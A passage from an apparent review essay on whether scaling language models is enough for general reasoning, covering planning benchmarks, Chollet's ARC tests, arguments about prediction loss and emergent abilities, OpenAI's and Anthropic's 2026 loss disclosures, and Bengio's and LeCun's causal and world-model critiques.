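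The collapse is real, but much of it may come from errors compounding over a long answer. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right will finish a five-disk Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time and an eight-disk one only 8% of the time. On a graph of success against number of disks, that looks like a sudden loss of ability. Apple replied that DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks with the randomness in its answers turned off. This rules out unlucky sampling, but a network can make mistakes without any randomness. Compounding errors don't explain the River Crossing failures, which remain Apple's best evidence.

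### Planning tests with larger problems

A better test of a "fundamental barrier" is whether later models get past it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. A 2026 revision of the paper gives these numbers of solved problems:

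| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner when the problems used ordinary names and nearly matched it when random strings replaced those names. Its reasoning text shows that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random strings. For example, it identified a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as the game Sokoban. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, because with random strings it solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the other four.

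These results refute the claim that language models can't plan without an outside checker. They also make the collapse Apple reported look like a limit of early-2025 models, since GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed about a third of the problems, but so did the planners, which ran out of time or memory. Marcus's claim that well-made symbolic systems generally don't have trouble with length holds for the Tower of Hanoi, which has a simple recipe, but not for hard planning problems.

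Kambhampati was right that bigger pretrained models would not be enough. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning. That training usually relies on programs that check answers, so one could say that outside checking now happens during training instead of when the model answers. Kambhampati is also still right that models can't guarantee a correct plan, so their plans need checking before anyone relies on them. The planners also ran on a single processor core, while the models needed racks of expensive chips.

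More recently, Kambhampati has criticised how people describe these models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argued that the text a model writes before its answer need not resemble human reasoning or reveal how the model reached the answer. This could well be true even of a model that plans perfectly.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

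Chollet's objection to scaling did not depend on models failing at any particular skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because unlimited training data lets developers "buy" as much skill as they like. A chess program can beat everyone and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weighting terms, the formula amounts to

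$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, and experience is what it gets from data or practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much new situations differ from those the system has already met. Training on more data adds experience, which raises the bottom of the fraction, and it can also lower the top because less of the test is new. A model can therefore gain skill from scale without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

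*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also doesn't refute the practical claim of the scaling hypothesis, since a system that learned inefficiently from most of the internet could still become able to do most people's jobs.

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, any black squares completely enclosed by the lines have turned yellow. Most people see this almost at once. The tasks draw only on knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate, such as objects,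 counting and symmetry. He kept some of the tasks secret so that nobody could train on them.

### Scores on the first two versions

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the first public contest, which ran for three months in 2020. The winner, a hand-written search program that used no language model, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. GPT-3 solved none when prompted directly. Four years later GPT-4o, a far more capable model by most other measures, solved about 5%. This benchmark gave critics of scaling better evidence than any other from the period.

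In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Early estimates of the cost were about $20 and $3,400 a task, but ARC Prize, which runs the tests, later raised them about tenfold. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier models could not, but denied that it was generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

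ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or change a rule with the context. At least two people had solved every task, though the average tester got only about 60%. The leading models scored under 5%, but not for long:

| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 contest | 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
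| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The contest described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) limits entrants' computing power, so its winner is not directly comparable with the big companies' models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) noted that single models sometimes nearly doubled their scores from one release to the next and were catching up with elaborate combinations of models at a fraction of the cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey covering results up to 2025, still reported a sharp drop in scores from the first version of ARC-AGI to the second, but the best models closed most of that gap within months.

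Chollet can reply that developers achieved these scores, too, by training heavily on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed in late 2025 that a Gemini model used the standard ARC colour scheme in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. The model could not have memorised the hidden answers that way, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles makes the hidden ones less new. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a model that gets an original puzzle right can apply the same rule to closely related tasks.

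Cost per task is also an incomplete measure of efficiency as Chollet defined it, because it covers the computing used to solve a puzzle but not the earlier training, which supplies most of a model's experience.

### Games without instructions

The third version replaced static grids with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player gets no instructions and must act to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so finishing a game in many more actions earns little. People could solve every game, but the best of the leading models scored 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026.

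*Tycho* (2026) reports that the highest verified score for any model released up to June was 1.52%, by Claude Opus 4.8, in a run that cost about $10,000. But on the public games, developers who added their own software around a model had reached 98.97% by July 15. Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, reached 100% on July 29 for about $3,000, using Claude Opus 5. It keeps one continuous conversation per game and can have a second agent write a program that simulates the game's rules, which it tests against the game so far.

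The two sets of figures are not comparable, because developers can study the public games and adjust their software to them, while the verified scores come from games the developers have not seen. One later entry, using GPT-6.1 Sol, reported a cost of only $158, but it had found its routes over repeated attempts, and under Chollet's definition that extra experience counts against a system.

Still, the model seems to do most of the reasoning, not the added software. With the newest models, Tycho used only 4–14% fewer actions when it wrote a program of the game's rules than when the model reasoned directly. Some of the gap between 1.52% and 100% may come from the conditions of the verified test. In September ARC Prize also began reporting results from a second set-up, which preserves a model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Scores on the hidden games under those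 conditions are better evidence about learning from scratch than a perfect score on the public games.

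## Whether lower prediction error means better reasoning

Chollet thought scaling would add skill without adding intelligence. Other sceptics, including some who admired GPT-3, expected loss (the average error of a model's predictions) to keep falling as models grew, but weren't sure this would make the models much better at reasoning.

### The argument from loss

The blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost, had run a Tumblr bot on a series of ever larger language models and had read tens of thousands of their outputs. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

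1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data, with no new ideas needed.
2. It could fall until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities, because it would have to continue an advanced mathematics textbook or a debate between leading economists.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

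nost accepted everything except the claim about affordable increases. Even if enough scale would eventually produce general intelligence, a noticeable improvement might take ten times the computing power or 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people care about might also sit in the last tiny sliver of loss above the randomness of text.

A model's reasoning could improve greatly with little change in its average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on careful reasoning, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but its average loss over all text falls by only 0.0022 nats, which would barely show on a loss curve. A visible drop might come from something else, such as knowing more names.

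Enthusiasts replied that scale had already made models smarter, since GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. nost thought the evidence for this was poor, because most of it came from prompting the models. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues, including the mistakes its writer would make, so its response to a prompt may not show the best it can do. Experimenters testing whether a mouse can solve a maze put food at the end to give it a reason to try. The equivalent for a language model is to train it on the task and measure its performance.

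On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or the extra parameters had hardly helped. At first, nost wrote that nobody knew which, then added a correction saying that a training method published in March 2021 had made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size. Nobody seemed to have tried the method on a model as large as GPT-3.

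nost also expected improvement to be gradual and spread thinly. Because the error is logarithmic, training gains most where a model is worst. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the error by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.12. A growing model therefore becomes passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. nost concluded that scaling mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that larger models would write sensibly for longer stretches but fail just as absurdly when they did fail.

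In a draft published in November 2021, nost forecast that larger models would automate most routine work with language and be "highly impactful, but banal". Their text would sound like abstract reasoning more often, but they would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it. nost no longer endorsed all of the draft when publishing it. The forecast was good about routine language work but badly wrong about abstract reasoning in the systems people now use, which prove open conjectures, though those systems have had a lot of training besides text prediction.

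### Pretraining gains that did not carry over

Two groups at Google found in 2021 that better pretraining scores did not always lead to better results on later tasks. One of them, Yi Tay and colleagues, trained and fine-tuned many versions of T5, a Google language model, for *Scale Efficiently*. Kaplan and colleagues had reported that a network's proportions hardly affect its loss, but Tay's group found that they mattered a good deal after fine-tuning. Deeper, narrower models matched the standard T5-base on later tasks with half the parameters, and trained 40% faster. Someone who chose between designs by their pretraining loss could easily have picked one that did worse on later tasks.

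*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, by Samira Abnar and colleagues, reports more than 4,800 experiments on image-recognition networks with ten million to ten billion parameters. As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on more than 20 later tasks levelled off, at different points for different tasks. In some cases, improving accuracy on a later task required lowering accuracy on the pretraining task. These networks learned to label pictures, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models, whose pretraining text covers a much wider range of tasks.

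DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, by Jack Rae and colleagues, gave more direct evidence in December 2021. The team compared Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, with smaller models of the same design on 152 tasks. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and least with logic and mathematics. On four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, Gopher got about 24% in high school mathematics and 25% in abstract algebra. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that scale alone would lead to breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

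The Gopher results matched almost exactly the pattern nost had predicted, though they came from a laboratory with every reason to want the opposite. But the models in those tests answered at once. When researchers had models write out their steps, as in the work on school mathematics, larger models gained much more than small ones. The Gopher results therefore underestimated what size could contribute to reasoning, although nobody could have seen that from Gopher's loss.

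### Questions that larger models got wrong more often

Some tests seemed to show that scaling made models worse. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in September 2021. It has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model with 6 billion parameters, GPT-J, was 17% less truthful than a similar model with 125 million.

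The explanation was that misconceptions are common on the web, so a better predictor of web text repeats them more accurately. Small models often gave vague or irrelevant answers, which counted as truthful because they contained no false claim. Lin and colleagues also chose 437 of the questions by discarding most of those GPT-3 got right, so Bowman's complaint about adversarially collected tests applies to GPT-3's absolute score.

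Results from Gopher and Chinchilla contradict the claim that predicting text better makes models less truthful. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Gopher scored 29.5% with no examples in its prompt. Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters but far more training text and a lower loss, scored 43.6%. With ten examples, Gopher scored 43.7% and Chinchilla scored 66.7%. The Chinchilla team took this to suggest that better modelling of the training data could by itself improve results on TruthfulQA.

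In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse. They offered $100,000 for the most important example. From 99 entries they chose 11 for the lowest prize and gave no higher awards. One winning task asked models to treat π as 462 and give its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. Another asked models to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy", and larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder".

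Jason Wei and colleagues soon tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had used five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again. They suggested that such tasks contain an easier task as a distraction, so that small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easy one, and large ones do the intended one. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 got 100% on one of the winning tasks, in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, even though the outcome suggests the opposite answer.

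The contest therefore found few tasks on which performance kept getting worse as models grew. It also showed that a downward trend in performance is as risky to extrapolate as an upward one. McKenzie and colleagues made the same point, and added that the cases they found could matter if developers relied on continually lowering loss to fix a model's behaviour.

### Sudden gains and scoring rules

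Other abilities seemed to appear all at once. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular skills can improve suddenly. They cited GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion.

In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks written by about 450 researchers, contained many examples. nost had written in July 2021 that GPT-3's arithmetic was the only such jump on record, and added a note about BIG-bench's early results that November.

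If abilities can appear without warning, one model's failure is weak evidence about the next model. But this unpredictability also undermines supporters' confident forecasts, because no one can tell from a smooth loss curve which abilities will appear.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if they are all right. If the errors are independent, then

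$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{L} = e^{-L\ell}, \qquad \ell = -\ln p$$

where ℓ is the loss per token. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points to the score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 adds 39 points, even though it lowers the loss by less. On a hundred-token answer, the score at 0.97 would be only 5%. The same improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden gain on one test and almost no gain on a test with longer answers.

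When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, the jumps mostly became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exact match or for ranking the correct multiple-choice option first. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" had similarly reported that, on several tasks, the probability of the right answer was already rising in small models whose scores were no better than chance.

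The choice of scoring rule explains many of the curves well, but the jumps still matter when only a fully correct answer is useful. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Partial credit can also reward a model for the easy parts of an answer, such as the last digit of a sum. Some jumps may not depend on the scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, about 2.2 in their set-up, and then improved. This happened even under scoring rules that give credit for getting closer.

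### Forecasting task scores from loss

Du and colleagues' other main finding supports the enthusiasts. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text, using the same network design and tokenizer. Models with equal loss then did about equally well on downstream tasks, whatever their size, so loss was a better guide to performance than parameter count. This doesn't really contradict Tay and colleagues, who varied the network design that Du and colleagues held fixed.

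Developers have since used small models to forecast the scores of large ones. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described an accurate forecast of how often the model would solve certain programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta first predicted how much probability the model would give to the right answers on a set of school science questions, then converted that probability into a score. The estimate extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power and was only slightly too low.

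Such forecasts work best for an average over many tasks or for a task where smaller models already have some success. Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast because a model's choice depends on the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the right one. If the right option's probability rises from 20% to 30% while a wrong option's rises from 25% to 40%, the model is better at predicting the right answer but still gets the question wrong.

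Forecasts for single tasks have a much worse record. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-analysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores followed a predictable curve on only 39% of tasks. On other tasks, scores levelled off, jumped, got worse or moved erratically. Seemingly minor choices, such as which text researchers used to measure loss, could change the trend. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that lower loss will make a model better overall, but much less confident that it will fix a particular weakness.

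### OpenAI's loss curve in 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to argue about this question without the loss figures of most leading models. That month, OpenAI released figures for 13 models, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two points, perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options per token, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

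These figures count against the worry that useful gains in ability would require unaffordable reductions in loss. They are less helpful for predicting which abilities will appear. As the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out on seeing the graph, nobody had said in advance that open problems would start being solved at 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He has suggested that developers might not even be testing for them yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This is close to the gap nost identified, since the curve gives a reason to expect new abilities but doesn't show which ones.

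Cotra, Denain and Cunningham placed the start of the recent, much faster fall in loss in February 2026. The relation between effort and loss may not have changed, however. gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. On that account, loss fell slowly because of OpenAI's difficulties, then quickly because it was catching up. Plotting loss against computing power instead of release date would help to settle this. Raschka has asked for such a graph, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

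Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, and notes that OpenAI's sample of held-out code is small. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could improve faster than their general ability. Ivanov tested for something like this in 19 reasoning models with public parameters, and found that measuring loss on web text or a mixture of other material, instead of code, made little difference to the results. This is reassuring, although OpenAI's own models could still behave differently.

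Loss is harder to compare across companies because it is usually an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. If a model's total error on a word is 1.2 nats, its loss is 0.6 when the word is two tokens and 0.4 when it is three, though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look better if loss per token were compared directly. Dividing the total error by characters instead of tokens solves this, but only if every company also uses the same text.

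### Different abilities at the same loss

Anthropic replied on December 4. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had been the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives some of Kaplan's figures, with scores on an index that Anthropic uses to track general capability:

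| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Of the two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and is more capable, as the enthusiasts would expect. But its better pretraining added 10 points over GPT-4o, while o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

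AI capabilities also accelerated for a time while loss barely changed at OpenAI, the leading developer. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's index of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

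nostalgebraist returned to the subject in November 2026, in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The comment argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's did so in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspected that both cases were the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic had simply reached later. If so, the second acceleration needs no separate explanation, such as AI systems helping to build their successors.

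These results fit one part of the 2021 draft surprisingly well. nost had said that prompts understate what a language model can do and that researchers should reward models for showing their abilities. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does roughly that, and models with the same loss became far more capable. It is still unclear how much of this ability was in the pretrained network and how much the later training created. If the ability was already there, the pretrained models contained much more than their outputs showed, and the draft was wrong to describe scaling as mere smoothing.

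Pretraining also seems to improve reasoning directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower loss in the pretrained model improves reasoning even when the model can't write out its steps. That contradicts the strongest form of the doubt, that falling loss only makes text sound more reasoned. In Ivanov's analysis, a formula using only a model's pretraining loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ability among the 19 models. The release date presumably reflects better training after pretraining.

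Pachocki had proposed loss partly as a basis for limits that companies would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better, a use that requires a more reliable measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that loss does not reflect later training and that nobody knows how low it can go. They add the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite measured loss on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could adjust the figure through choices in training or testing, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. These problems matter much less to a researcher comparing models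 of one design, because nobody is trying to make the loss look worse.

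## System 2 and causal representation learning

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, doubted that scaling up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would be enough. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for helping to develop it. Both wanted to keep neural networks but have them learn how actions change the world. Bengio thought the networks needed more built-in assumptions, while LeCun thought they needed a different training goal.

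### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms System 1 and System 2 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, and people use it to recognise a friend's face or complete "2 + 2". System 2 is slow and takes effort, and most people need it to work out 17 × 24. A driver on a familiar road can rely on System 1 and chat with a passenger, but may need System 2 and ask for quiet when roadworks block the way.

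In December 2019, about six weeks before the first scaling-laws paper, Bengio applied this division to AI in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), a lecture at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He asked whether it was enough to "Just get a bigger brain?" and answered that deep learning was still far from human-level AI. He said networks needed too many examples, depended on human labels and made stupid errors. He classed current deep learning as System 1 and hoped that future deep learning would add System 2.

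The main worry was distribution shift. People can deal with situations unlike any they have experienced by recombining things they already know, as when someone trapped in a car breaks the window with a headrest. Bengio thought neural networks were bad at this.

### Built-in assumptions for new situations

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gave the fullest statement of the programme. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, many image networks have a built-in assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Every learner needs an inductive bias because the data alone never determine what to expect in unseen cases. Goyal and Bengio called more data and computing power "important but insufficient" without further biases, and proposed several.

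One assumption was that dependencies between high-level concepts are sparse. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is a strong prediction that involves very few things, whereas nobody can predict a pixel nearly as well from three others. A network that searches for variables with this property should therefore find ones closer to the concepts people have words for.

Another idea was that knowledge comes in reusable modules. A rule such as "if X is human and X is hungry, X looks for food" applies to anyone, so a learner shouldn't need to relearn it for each person. In a simulation of bouncing balls, each ball can follow the same rule of motion independently, and the balls need to interact only when they collide. When something changes, the learner should have to adjust only one or two modules.

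The third was a bottleneck of attention, which Goyal and Bengio took from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and can all read the contents of a small shared workspace. Because the workspace holds only a few items, hard thinking has to proceed in steps. This limit also forces the processes to use a common format, so "there is a fire" can have the same effect on the rest of the brain whether it comes from sight or smell.

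In the 2022 revision of their paper, Goyal and Bengio described inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and conceded that the advantage of these biases may shrink on very large datasets. Their conclusion also allowed that scaling up might help to close the gap between AI and people. Their position was therefore much milder than a claim that scaling must fail.

### Structural causal models

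The assumption about modules has a more exact version in the theory of causation. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues argued that most machine learning works only while conditions stay the same. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but bringing in more storks won't produce more babies. A purely statistical model can't distinguish between a country that already has many storks and one where they have been brought in, because it describes only which things occur together.

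A structural causal model describes how each thing comes about. For variables X₁ to Xₙ, it consists of assignments

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where PAᵢ are the direct causes of Xᵢ, fᵢ is the mechanism that produces Xᵢ from them, and Uᵢ is noise that covers everything else. The noise terms are independent of each other, and no variable is its own cause, even indirectly.

An intervention replaces one or more of these assignments and leaves the others alone. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but forcing everyone to close their umbrellas doesn't stop the rain, because the assignment for rain doesn't include umbrellas. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient would have had heart failure if they had taken up exercise a year earlier. To answer it, one infers the noise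 terms for that patient, changes the assignment for exercise and works out the result.

Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one reveals nothing about them. If so, a small change in the data will usually come from a change in one or a few mechanisms. They want networks to discover the right variables and mechanisms from raw input such as pixels, and call this causal representation learning.

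### Altitude and temperature

Their example is a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. There are two ways to write the joint distribution:

$$P(A,T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) = P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$$

Both are always true, so both fit the data perfectly. But altitude affects temperature, not the other way round. Carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, while heating the thermometer doesn't change its altitude.

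Suppose that stations are either high or low and either cold or mild, that 90% of high stations are cold and that 20% of low ones are. One country has half its stations at high altitude, and another has a fifth:

| Share of stations | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High, among all | 50% | 20% |
| Cold, among high ones | 90% | 90% |
| Cold, among low ones | 20% | 20% |
| Cold, among all | 55% | 34% |
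| High, among cold ones | 82% | 53% |
| High, among mild ones | 11% | 3% |

A learner that uses the causal form (the first three rows) has to change one number when it moves to the second country, while a learner that uses the other form (the last three rows) has to change all three. If each variable has N categories instead of two, the causal learner must re-estimate N − 1 numbers and the other learner N² − 1, which for ten categories means 9 and 99.

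Bengio and colleagues had tested this idea in 2019 with simulated pairs of variables. They trained a model of each form on plenty of data, changed the distribution of the cause, and let both models adapt. The causal model adapted faster, and its advantage was clearest after about 10 to 30 new examples. With enough examples, both recovered completely and their predictions were indistinguishable. The experiment therefore supports using causal structure where new data are scarce, but supporters of scaling can reply that a model trained on enough situations will encounter few new ones.

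### Why reading is more than passive observation

A learner with data from only one of the countries couldn't have known which form was the causal one. Any correlation between two variables has at least three possible explanations: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise.

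A third variable sometimes helps determine the direction of causation, because different causal graphs can imply different patterns of independence. But many graphs imply the same pattern. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, then A and C are independent once B is known, and the same is true if both arrows are reversed. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can settle some of these cases. Otherwise the learner needs an intervention, or data from settings where the mechanisms differ.

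This doesn't prove that language models can't learn about causes from reading alone, though people often took it that way. Much of the text the models read describes interventions, including drug trials, repair manuals and complaints that restarting a router didn't help. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves recognise an intermediate kind of data that a learner observes passively but that contains the effects of interventions. Other text states directly that air gets colder with altitude. The theorem about correlations applies to a table of altitudes and temperatures, but not to an encyclopedia article that explains the table.

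In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether agents could learn a strategy for finding causes from passive training. They trained agents only to imitate an expert's experiments, without letting them act during training. The agents still had to be able to act during testing, but they could then experiment on causal systems they hadn't met before and use what they found. Passive training had therefore taught them a strategy as well as particular causal facts.

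### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's objection concerned what networks learn to predict. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous numbers of trials. He proposed that people already have a world model, which they use to predict what will happen next and what would happen if they acted differently. They know that a car taking a bend too fast will skid, so they don't need to find out by trying.

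In 2022 LeCun thought that such a model should learn mostly from video, and that predicting every pixel was hopeless. Nobody can forecast how each leaf on a tree will move. The joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead turns the present x and the future y into abstract representations sₓ and s_y, and predicts one from the other. Its error is

$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

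where D measures the distance between the prediction and the actual representation, and z stands for whatever the present leaves open. If a car approaches a fork in the road, the representations can keep its position and speed and drop the texture of the pavement, while z says whether it goes left or right. The danger is that the network will map every input to the same representation, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Training therefore also rewards representations that keep a lot of information about their inputs.

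LeCun gave two reasons why scaling language models would not be enough. The first was that predicting a probability for every possible token works for text, which has a limited vocabulary, but not for video. The second was that language models could reason only in very limited ways, because they could not search for actions that would achieve a goal. He wrote that giving such a model a new goal on the fly was "essentially impossible".

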